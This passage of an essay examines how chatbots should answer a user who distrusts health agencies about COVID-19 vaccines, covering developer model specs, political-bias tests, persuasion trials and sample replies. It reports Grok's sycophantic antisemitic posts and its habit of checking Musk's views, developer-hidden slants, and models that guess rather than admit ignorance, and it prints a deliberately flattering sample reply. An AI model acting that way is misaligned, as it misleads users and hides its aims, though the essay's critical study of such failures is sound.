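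A chatbot could still apply a bad standard consistently. Counting only peer-reviewed studies, for example, would exclude the leaked memos, court records and witnesses that often expose cover-ups, even though the rule sounds neutral. The most defensible meaning of "unbiased" probably combines the last two. The chatbot would apply standards suited to the type of claim, apply them to everyone, and then report the result in proportion.

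### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has detailed rules on objectivity. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out the considerations without taking a stance. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but by default it shouldn't try to persuade the user. A debunking dialogue would break this rule unless the user had asked for one.

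These rules are sensible but hardest to apply to users who reject the usual sources. To use reliable sources, the model must first decide which sources are reliable, and that is the question such a user is asking. OpenAI also tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support, but a view's acceptance can differ from its support. Many people think it at least possible that the COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the disease, although the evidence is strongly against it. A chatbot that followed acceptance alone would give the claim far more space than the evidence justifies.

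On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version with one structured around five values, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity is still the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

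The vaccine message is difficult because it is ambiguous. By asking for "not the official line", the user might be explicitly requesting the critics' perspective, which the model may provide. Or she might want the truth and doubt that the agencies will tell it, in which case a one-sided answer would fail her. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now warns against models privately deciding what a person "really" wants, because this risks paternalism. So a model that is unsure which she means has a reason to ask.

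Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), gives more attention to autonomy. It asks the company's model, Claude, to protect users' epistemic autonomy by offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking. It accepts that people may depend on a source they can't check, such as a good doctor or encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to how reliable the source is. This is close to the test that reliance should match reliability.

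On contested questions, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a judge or civil servant, who serves people on every side and keeps most personal opinions private. This reticence is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even to people who won't welcome it. Both companies therefore reject false balance and ask for something close to weighing factual claims by the evidence and giving no opinion on questions of value.

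Published rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its rules. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains a similar warning about Claude.

Other companies can also change the rules for products they build on these models. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model gives this opinion as its own to a user who may not know about the instruction. OpenAI forbids some intentional deception by developers, and says that outside customisation must not bias ChatGPT in ways that undermine informed opinions. But someone using a clinic's or campaign group's chatbot can't assume it is designed to be objective.

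OpenAI allows this partly because it doesn't want to decide what is good for everyone. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality". That worry is reasonable when it concerns values, but it is a weaker reason for letting a developer hide a slant from users.

### How companies test for political bias

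Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave several models 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two replies in each pair were equally engaged and helpful.

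| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A Claude model graded the replies, which raises an obvious concern about favouritism. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the same replies, the two judges agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters doing a similar task. This makes simple favouritism less likely, though the two models could share a bias that neither company has noticed.

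Scores have since risen. In October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer Claude models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run site could not find the number of prompt pairs in Anthropic's test, the grader or the margin of error. It ran its own 36 pairs through two of the models, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This is a weak check because 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

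OpenAI's test is closer to the problem of distrustful users. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five positions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model checked the replies for five faults: expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, refusing without good reason, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and intensifying it. The last two are the ways a chatbot can fail the vaccine user.

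GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. However, that figure covers all replies, the great majority of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence of how often political questions get biased answers.

The questions people usually ask may also differ from those in the tests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01%. They more often wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. For people seeking information, which facts the chatbot chooses probably matters more than whether it would write equally good essays for both parties.

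Paired prompts would also be a poor test for the vaccine question. If one user asks for proof that the vaccines killed more people than the disease, and another asks for proof of the opposite, a model that weighs evidence should answer them differently. A judge looking for symmetry would mark that model down and pass one that gave each user an equally confident and selective case. The method works for rival political values, where a fair assistant should serve both sides equally well. For factual disputes, a better test would keep the evidence the same and change only who benefits, for example by attributing the same trial data to a vaccine company in one prompt and a herbal medicine company in the other.

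### When Grok assumed the media were biased

Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the clearest example of a developer building distrust of institutions into a chatbot. In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In the same prompt, xAI told Grok that it didn't need to repeat this to the user, that it should look for sources representing all parties, and that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

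On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later it apologised and blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had instructed Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, to be engaging, and not to worry about offending people. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already expressed, including hate speech.

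If xAI's explanation is right, the instruction about the media didn't cause the posts, and the failure was closer to extreme sycophancy. But the explanation comes from the company responsible, and several instructions changed within a few days, so outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had another problem. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects such as the war in Gaza, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and had then looked for what xAI or Musk thought. The company changed the prompt to require independent analysis.

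Even without these failures, the instruction about the media was a poor way to make a model unbiased. Opinion in the press is often slanted, and looking for sources on all sides is good advice. But a model that assumes bias discounts a careful newspaper as much as a careless one, and it still has to get its information from somewhere. Flaws in newspapers don't make posts on X more reliable. xAI published the system prompt, but most users probably never read it, and telling the model not to mention its assumption conflicts with the test that a model's aim should be open.

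### A government definition

Two weeks after the Grok posts, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

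In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Agencies also have to obtain basic documentation about each model and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. They had until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures.

The exception for judgements that users can see is a good rule, and stricter than OpenAI's policy for outside developers. But the order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and names no comparable idea from the political right. A vendor could reasonably conclude that the government will look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant, so the order doesn't clearly meet its own standard.

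The order applies only to federal purchases, but the same companies sell similar models to the public, which gives a user who distrusts the government a new reason to wonder about the chatbot. The two principles may also conflict with the government's own statements. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although large studies in several countries have found no link. A truth-seeking model would have to contradict the agency, and it should explain why by describing the studies, since neither the agency's old position nor its new one settles whether vaccines cause autism.

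### Whether users can see bias

Developers could instead let users decide which answers are biased. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected around 180,000 judgements from about 10,000 Americans on 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a lean, though Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using them.

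These results are hard to dismiss because Republicans and Democrats agreed. If only Republicans had seen a slant to the left, they might simply have disliked the answers, but Democrats had no such reason to see a slant towards their own side. However, an answer can seem slanted and still be accurate. If the evidence on a question favours a position more common on the left, an accurate answer will seem to lean left, and making it look neutral would make it less accurate.

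People on opposite sides can also see opposite biases in the same material. In an experiment reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students American television reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Probably no version of the reports would have satisfied both groups.

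A more recent experiment shows that people's trust depends partly on who seems to be agreeing with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot in September 2025. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares the version that shared the participant's party and opinion with the other three. Polarisation is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, on scales from 0 to 100.

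| Chatbot | Polarisation | Satisfaction (5-point scale) | Trust in AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

The two chatbots that defied expectations reduced polarisation without changing people's views on the issue. The agreeing opponent mainly made people warmer towards the other party, while the disagreeing ally made them cooler towards their own. The disagreeing opponent also reduced polarisation, but not when Kim and colleagues included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. When they surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone.

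Trust in AI was lowest after the two chatbots that defied expectations, the political ally who disagreed with the user and the opponent who agreed. Disagreement alone can't explain this, because people trusted AI less after an opponent who agreed with them than after one who didn't. A Republican chatbot that defended a Democrat's opinion may have seemed fake. But Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and they compared every other version with the ally who agreed, so the results can't show whether the other chatbots lowered trust or the agreeable ally raised it.

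A distrustful user might react similarly to a good answer. She may expect a chatbot either to defend both the agencies and the vaccines or to criticise both. A chatbot that describes an agency's failures and then says the vaccines are much safer than the disease fits neither pattern, and she may suspect a trick. This is only a guess, because the experiment was about political parties.

Perceived fairness is therefore a poor target for training. Users tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased, and in the conspiracy experiments they rated an AI that was misleading them as no more biased than one that wasn't. A developer who rewarded models for seeming fair would probably end up rewarding sycophancy again. User ratings are more useful as a warning of bias, especially when people complain about a slant in their own favour. Developers could also ask people who hold a view whether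 the chatbot describes it as they would. A vaccine critic could say yes and still reject the chatbot's conclusion.

An answer can be unbiased in its method even if the reader rejects the usual sources, and she can check part of that method herself. It may still seem biased to her.

### The chatbot is an institution's product too

A user who turns from a health agency to ChatGPT is still relying on a large institution. AI companies choose the training data, write the rules their chatbots follow and decide which faults to test for. Consulting the chatbot after the agency doesn't make it a neutral judge of the agency.

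A doctor has discretion because a medical board can take away her licence if she abuses it. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a professional's discretion with no licence to lose, no liability and nobody who faces consequences for a bad decision. This is somewhat overstated, since people can sue AI companies and stop paying them. But if a chatbot misleads a user about a vaccine, the user has no equivalent of a medical board to complain to.

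It can also be hard to predict what answers the rules will produce. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counts seven absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution and at least 14 values that Claude has to weigh against each other, listed in no particular order. Two careful readers could expect different answers to the same sensitive question. Lawfare also raises the question of whose ethics the document contains.

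Developers also have their own interests. The lawyer Yuval Shany and his co-authors ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers examining the company critically, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Users can test a model by asking it to criticize its developer, and OpenAI's 2025 rules require its models to write a critique of OpenAI on request. A critical answer is only weak evidence of independence, though, because companies know that people will ask. Companies also have customers to please. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. None of this shows that any company has changed its models' answers about vaccines, but a user who doubts scientists because they receive government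 funding has the same kind of reason to doubt these companies.

Models get much of their information about public affairs from newspapers, encyclopedias, journals and official documents, the sources a distrustful user may want to avoid. If a chatbot's answer matches press reports because it was trained on them, the match isn't independent evidence that the reports are true.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions to which a model can answer "I don't know." *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than "I don't know," to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for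 Gemini 4 Argon. The firm did not run all the models at the same effort setting.

These figures cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so they aren't overall error rates. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 30, or about 18 questions, so it is right about 80% of the time when it answers. The other guesses wrongly on 4% of the 30 and is right about 98% of the time when it answers. Both may sound equally sure, so a user can't tell from their tone which kind of model she is using. The difference matters most on obscure points, where she is also less likely to find a good source to check the answer.

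All this justifies caution, but the limits on reasonable distrust apply to chatbots too. A user who accepts a chatbot's criticism of an agency but rejects its defence of a vaccine only because a company built the chatbot is applying two standards to the same source. She could ask models from competing companies the same question and start by checking the claims they disagree on.

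## How a model should answer a distrustful user

A chatbot could answer the message about hidden vaccine dangers in several ways. A flattering reply might read:

> You're right to question this. The vaccines can inflame the heart, and US regulators knew it in 2021. Their scientists have linked children's deaths to Pfizer's vaccine. When people asked for the files on that vaccine, officials proposed releasing them over decades. Most people never look past the official line, so it's worth digging further.

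A dismissive reply might read:

> The idea that health agencies hid the dangers of the COVID-19 vaccines is misinformation. The vaccines are safe and effective, serious side effects are rare, and the authorities monitor them closely. You can get accurate information from the CDC's website or your doctor.

A falsely balanced reply might read:

> People disagree strongly about this. Critics say the vaccines have killed many people and that regulators hid the evidence. Supporters say the vaccines have saved many lives and that serious side effects are rare. Both sides can cite studies and experts. Only you can decide which side is more convincing.

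A reply that serves the user's autonomy would give her more to work with:

> You're asking how dangerous the vaccines are and whether officials hid it. The mRNA vaccines can inflame the heart, mostly in teenage boys and young men. For the 2023–24 vaccines, US insurance records show about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24. Most cases are mild, but a few people have probably died. COVID-19 can inflame the heart too. Among teenage boys in England, there were about 11 extra cases per million after infection and 9 per million after a second Pfizer dose. I'm very confident that the vaccines have killed far fewer people than the disease. A French study of 28 million adults found that vaccinated people were less likely to die of any cause over the next four years, although they were probably healthier to begin with. I'm less sure how much officials held back. They put the heart risk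 on the label in 2021, but the public only heard in late 2025 that government scientists suspected the vaccine in several children's deaths. That looks like slow disclosure to me. I know of no good evidence that they hid mass deaths. If records from several countries showed more deaths among vaccinated people than among similar unvaccinated people, I'd change my mind. Senator Ron Johnson, who thinks there was a cover-up, published the scientists' review with his letter of 11 May 2026, so you can read it yourself. What first made you suspect a cover-up?

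The facts in the flattering reply are true, but it omits that the regulators who knew about the heart risk in 2021 also put it on the label that year, and it gives no rates for any of these harms. The dismissive reply is more accurate about the medical risk, but it relies entirely on the authorities the user has ruled out, and "rare" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The falsely balanced reply is passively sycophantic because it presents a lopsided question as even and then declines to answer it.

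Only the fourth reply gives the user specific claims to check or dispute. Researchers have tested some of its features but not others.

### Separating the danger from the cover-up

The reply first separates the message's two claims, one about officials' secrecy and the other about danger. If a model treats them as one, the user can mistake a true story about secrecy for evidence of danger, or good safety data for evidence that the officials hid nothing.

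There is no direct evidence that splitting the claims improves users' judgement, but research on conversations with delusional or distressed users suggests that a model should question a doubtful premise early. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) argues that each time a model leaves a delusional belief unchallenged, it builds up a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. Someone who suspects a cover-up isn't delusional, but a model that spends five replies explaining how a cover-up might have worked implies that there was one.

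Asking for unbiased evidence may not protect the user either. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) examines what models assume about their users. Models were more sycophantic when they assumed that the user wanted objectivity, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

### Granting a real risk at its real size

Myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, is the best-established serious harm from the mRNA vaccines that Pfizer and Moderna make. In the National Academies' *Evidence Review of the Adverse Effects of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2024), an expert committee concluded that Pfizer's vaccine can cause it. The committee thought the evidence was against the vaccine causing heart attacks, strokes from blocked arteries or female infertility, and found too little evidence to decide on every other possible harm it studied. So a model can say that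 the link to myocarditis is well established, but not that the evidence rules out every other harm.

The size of the risk depends on the person and the vaccine. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) had both companies add new estimates to their labels. Insurance claims for the 2023–24 vaccines showed about 8 cases of inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining per million doses among people under 65, and about 27 per million among males aged 12 to 24. The Stanford physician Jake Scott gives rates from a separate CDC monitoring system in *The COVID vaccine myocarditis signal was real but is now resolved*, an opinion piece for CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

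| Vaccine | Myocarditis cases per million doses, ages 12 to 39 |
|---|---|
| Original vaccine, second dose (2021–22) | 38 |
| Original vaccine, booster | 25 |
| 2022–23 vaccine | 2 |
| 2023–24 vaccine | 5 |
| 2024–25 vaccine | 2 |

Scott considers the problem resolved because slightly under 2 people per million would develop myocarditis anyway. That may be right for the whole age group, but his figures combine young men, who are at highest risk, with women and older adults. For the 2023–24 vaccines, his rate is 5 per million, while the label's rate for young males is 27. The two systems count cases differently, so age and sex may explain only part of the gap. Even so, a model shouldn't tell the parents of a 17-year-old boy that the risk is gone. The figures also don't cover the newest vaccines, which the FDA approved in August 2026 (ABC News, *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines*, 2026).

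The word "mild" also needs some qualification. The FDA's label describes a study in which heart scans commonly still showed signs of injury about five months after vaccination. Nobody yet knows what those signs mean for patients' long-term health.

The comparison with infection favours the vaccines less clearly than many summaries suggest. In the English study of 5.1 million children that Scott cites, teenage boys had 11 extra cases per million after infection and 9 after a second dose. Vaccinated boys can still catch the virus, so some face both risks. The case for vaccinating teenagers in 2021 rested partly on other dangers of infection, including a severe inflammatory illness that affected 84 per million unvaccinated adolescents. According to Scott, that illness has since almost disappeared.

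A newer American study found a clearer advantage for vaccination. CIDRAP's *mRNA COVID vaccine linked to lower risk of myocarditis in teens* reports that, in the health records of nearly 4.1 million people aged 16 to 25, myocarditis and death were both more common after infection than after Pfizer's vaccine. But the researchers classed 88% of these people as neither vaccinated nor infected by September 2025, which is hard to believe. The records probably missed many vaccinations and most mild infections, which would make infection look more dangerous than it is. A careful model would use this study as supporting evidence at most. It could still follow the researchers' advice to give people the absolute risk as well as the comparison.

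People seem to trust a message more when it admits a risk, though it sometimes persuades them less. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) had British people read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced one that covered risks and uncertainties. People with negative or neutral views of the vaccines trusted the balanced message more, and participants were about equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either one. Both teams tested written messages, so chatbots might have a different effect.

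### Whether the model should say what it thinks

A model influences a user by choosing which facts to include, even before it states a conclusion. Stating the conclusion lets her see which way the model leans and check its facts for a slant in that direction. It might also make a user who wants to judge for herself feel pressured, especially if the model sounds sure and has far more information than she does. Giving the evidence first lets her form her own view before she reads the model's.

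The objection is stronger if the model keeps repeating its conclusion. The model should state its view once, give reasons and move on unless the user raises the subject again. If she asks it to lay out the evidence and let her decide, it should withhold its view, since she has chosen to work that way.

One objection to a model always withholding its conclusions is that this is evasive. Users often take a chatbot's silence as agreement, so someone who suspects that a vaccine has caused mass deaths could leave the conversation more convinced. Questions of value are different. For example, whether a healthy 17-year-old should have another dose depends partly on how his family weighs a small risk from the vaccine against a small risk from infection, so the model can give them the figures and let them decide.

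The fourth reply gives separate levels of confidence for the danger and the cover-up. No trial has shown that this helps distrustful users, and it can help only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. But expressing equal confidence in both claims would mislead the user about at least one of them, because the evidence on the death toll is much stronger than the evidence on what officials knew.

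### Evidence that does not rest on the distrusted agency

The fourth reply relies on French death records for its main conclusion because a user who distrusts American agencies has less reason to doubt them. Laura Semenzato and colleagues (2025) followed about 22.7 million vaccinated and 5.9 million unvaccinated adults aged 18 to 59 in France. The vaccinated group had a 25% lower risk of death over about four years. They also died less often from causes unrelated to COVID-19, which suggests that they were already healthier, so the study doesn't show that vaccination prevented a quarter of deaths. But if the vaccines had killed about as many people as COVID-19 did, the vaccinated group's lower death rate would be hard to explain.

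Counting deaths from any cause also makes vaccine deaths harder to hide, because a vaccine death that officials blamed on something else would still appear in the total. However, the French researchers worked for a public body, and France recommended the vaccines too. Their study is therefore strong evidence for someone who distrusts the CDC, but weaker for someone who thinks governments worked together.

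That user might give more weight to evidence from the vaccines' critics. In a letter, Republican senator Johnson (2026) accuses the previous administration's health officials of "willful blindness" to vaccine harms. With it he published an internal FDA review of all 96 reports of American children dying after COVID-19 vaccination that the agency had received by August 2025. FDA staff classed none of the deaths as certainly due to the vaccine, two as probably due to it and five as possibly due to it. They thought a link was unlikely in 62 cases and couldn't assess the other 27. Five of the seven probable or possible deaths involved myocarditis. Johnson sees the review as further evidence of a cover-up.

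The FDA wrote this review under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a health secretary who has long criticised vaccines. If the vaccines had killed thousands of children, an agency with that leadership would probably have found more than seven plausible cases. But the true number could be higher than seven, because the review covered only reported deaths. It also didn't cover adults.

A model should also avoid turning the seven deaths into a rate, which FDA staff warned their data can't support. Inside Medicine's *FDA vaccine chief's memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths* divided them by the 138 million doses meant for children under 12 and got at most one death in 19.7 million doses. But the children who died were aged 7 to 16, so the calculation leaves out the doses teenagers received. It also counts doses that manufacturers distributed but nobody used.

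There is some evidence that people respond to sources who seem to be speaking against their own side. When Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", the most effective one came from a Republican politician. Johnson isn't an exact parallel, since he published the review to support his own case. But the user can read it knowing that Johnson disagrees with the chatbot.

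Naming a specific document is safer than telling a distrustful user to search, because searches that repeat a rumour's wording often lead to unreliable sites. The model can also state what would change its conclusion, so the user can see whether that conclusion depends on evidence. Nobody appears to have tested whether either practice helps users judge an answer.

### Chatbots compared with official leaflets

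In the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, conversations usually changed minds more than written messages did. Trials with vaccine-hesitant parents give less support for chatbots. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. The parents' children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or the parents weren't sure whether they had been.

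Some parents read their own country's official material for at least three minutes. Others talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and had been given each parent's main reason for holding back. A comparison group received neither. The table shows how much higher each group's stated likelihood of vaccinating was than the comparison group's, in standard deviations.

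| What parents received | Immediately | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot with its usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect |
| Chatbot with short, conversational replies | 0.33 | No clear effect |

The chatbots did no better than the leaflets at first, and only the leaflets had a detectable effect after 45 days. Neither the chatbots nor the leaflets detectably increased the number of children vaccinated. More parents also abandoned the survey during the chatbot sessions (39 and 33 in the two groups) than in the leaflet group (9).

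The political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had a more lasting effect, with 36% to 42% of it remaining after a month. They were also compared with a weaker alternative, written messages of 200 words, while the leaflets were about 600 words or longer. A good leaflet already answers the most common worries, so a conversation has less to add. Conspiracy believers have more varied reasons for their beliefs, which a leaflet is less likely to cover.

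The trial by Sehgal and colleagues does not show that a chatbot should send the vaccine user an official leaflet, because parents can be reluctant to vaccinate without distrusting health agencies. The researchers asked about trust in public health institutions beforehand and found no sign that the effects depended on parents' baseline beliefs, but a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

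Two other trials had better results for chatbots. In an American trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, although parents spent much longer with the chatbot and the researchers measured the effect only in the same session. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial in China that gave parents access to a chatbot for two weeks. Of the 1,294 parents offered it, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents who received usual care. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the usual-care group. Longer access might explain the difference from Sehgal's trial, but the Chinese trial had no leaflet group, so it is hard to know how much the conversations contributed.

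All these trials counted movement towards vaccination as success, which is reasonable for a health service but doesn't measure autonomy. A parent may learn the true size of a risk, reason well and still decline, or may agree without reasoning well because a chatbot was encouraging.

### Asking questions instead of telling

The fourth reply ends with a question partly because the model needs the answer, whereas the AI in the debunking dialogues already had each participant's reasons for believing the theory. Questions might also help people reason. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. People were better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it explained the flaw, even though its explanations were always correct.

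Asking questions suits errors that people can find by reasoning. A model could ask a user whether an agency's delay in publishing a risk shows how large the risk is, and she might see for herself that it doesn't. But she can't work out the rate of myocarditis in young men by answering questions, and a chatbot that answered a request for evidence only with questions would be evasive.

Health researchers have tried a related approach called motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back and helps people find their own reasons to change. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused COVID-19 vaccines or taken them involuntarily. For five weeks, half used an online course with a chatbot that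 took this approach, while the others received links to government websites. The two groups did not differ significantly in vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome. Right after the course, the chatbot group felt more ready to be vaccinated and trusted the government more, each by about half a standard deviation.

The gain in trust is interesting because the debunking dialogues barely affected trust, but the evidence for it is weak. The course included a lesson on the government's efforts, which may explain the gain better than the interviewing does. Li and colleagues also removed the top 30% of outliers before their analysis, which makes the positive results hard to interpret.

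Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, built a similar chatbot for people unsure about eating better. Participants' intentions to change their diet rose, but their knowledge and perceptions did not. That is a good result for someone who already wants to eat better and needs encouragement, but it would be a poor one for someone asking whether a vaccine is dangerous, because her intentions would have changed without her learning anything.

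A model can listen in the same way without trying to get her vaccinated. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for engaging with a view without deferring to it. They sensibly tell the model to restate the user's concern before responding and never to attribute to her a view she hasn't expressed. But they also recommend positive statements, such as one about how fortunate we are to have "amazing medical advances", which the vaccine user would probably take for the official line. There is also little sign that empathy helps on its own. In Sehgal's trial, parents whose conversations focused more on personal empathy ended up less willing to vaccinate, though the chatbot may have shown more sympathy to parents who were already reluctant.

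### When the user rejects every source

Suppose the user replies that the French researchers work for the state, the FDA can't be trusted under any president and Johnson is a politician. More links are unlikely to help. The model could write:

> You don't trust any of the sources I've offered, so I'll stop adding more. What did you read or see that convinced you, and what makes it more reliable than these? If you can name a kind of evidence that would show the vaccines are safer than you think, I'll look for it, and I'll tell you if it supports your view instead. My view hasn't changed, but you don't have to share it.

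If the user suggests life insurers as a source, because they lose money when customers die young, the model should look for their figures and report them whether or not they support her view. If she names a website that sells vaccine "detox" pills, the model should discuss its claims but mention the seller's financial interest, even if that annoys her.

If the user says that nothing could reassure her, the model can point out, without ridicule, that she would believe in the danger whether or not it existed. It could also ask whether she would defend a smaller claim that may be possible to investigate, for example that one company delayed reporting a side effect.

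No trial has tested a reply like this on people who reject every source, and many of them would probably remain unconvinced. The model should accept that outcome rather than hint at agreement to end on better terms, because the user may later cite the chatbot as another source that confirmed a cover-up.

### When the user is right

Suppose instead that the model had said no child's death was linked to the vaccines, and the user sends it the FDA review. A good answer would correct the error and say how far the correction reaches:

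> You're right, and I was wrong. FDA staff judged two children's deaths probably related to the vaccine and five possibly related. So the heart inflammation may be fatal in rare cases, and the staff noted that the label didn't mention this. I still think the vaccines have killed far fewer people than the disease, but I now think officials should have told the public sooner.

The user might then say that the true number was at least ten and that the government reduced it. In a November 2025 memo, Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine official, wrote that "no fewer than 10" deaths were related and that "the real number is higher". The next month, Inside Medicine reported that Prasad's claim was false because staff had found between zero and seven. A model relying on that report would have told the user that Prasad got his own staff's count wrong.

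Emails that Johnson released in June 2026 showed that the number had a basis. *New Information Disclosed* (Hoeg, 2026) reports that FDA staff told Prasad about ten probable or possible deaths before he wrote the memo, and cut the figure to seven afterwards. One of the cases they removed was a 15-year-old boy who had myocarditis and drowned six days after vaccination. Tracy Beth Høeg, a former senior FDA official who had raised concerns about the deaths herself, asks whether the staff were pressured.

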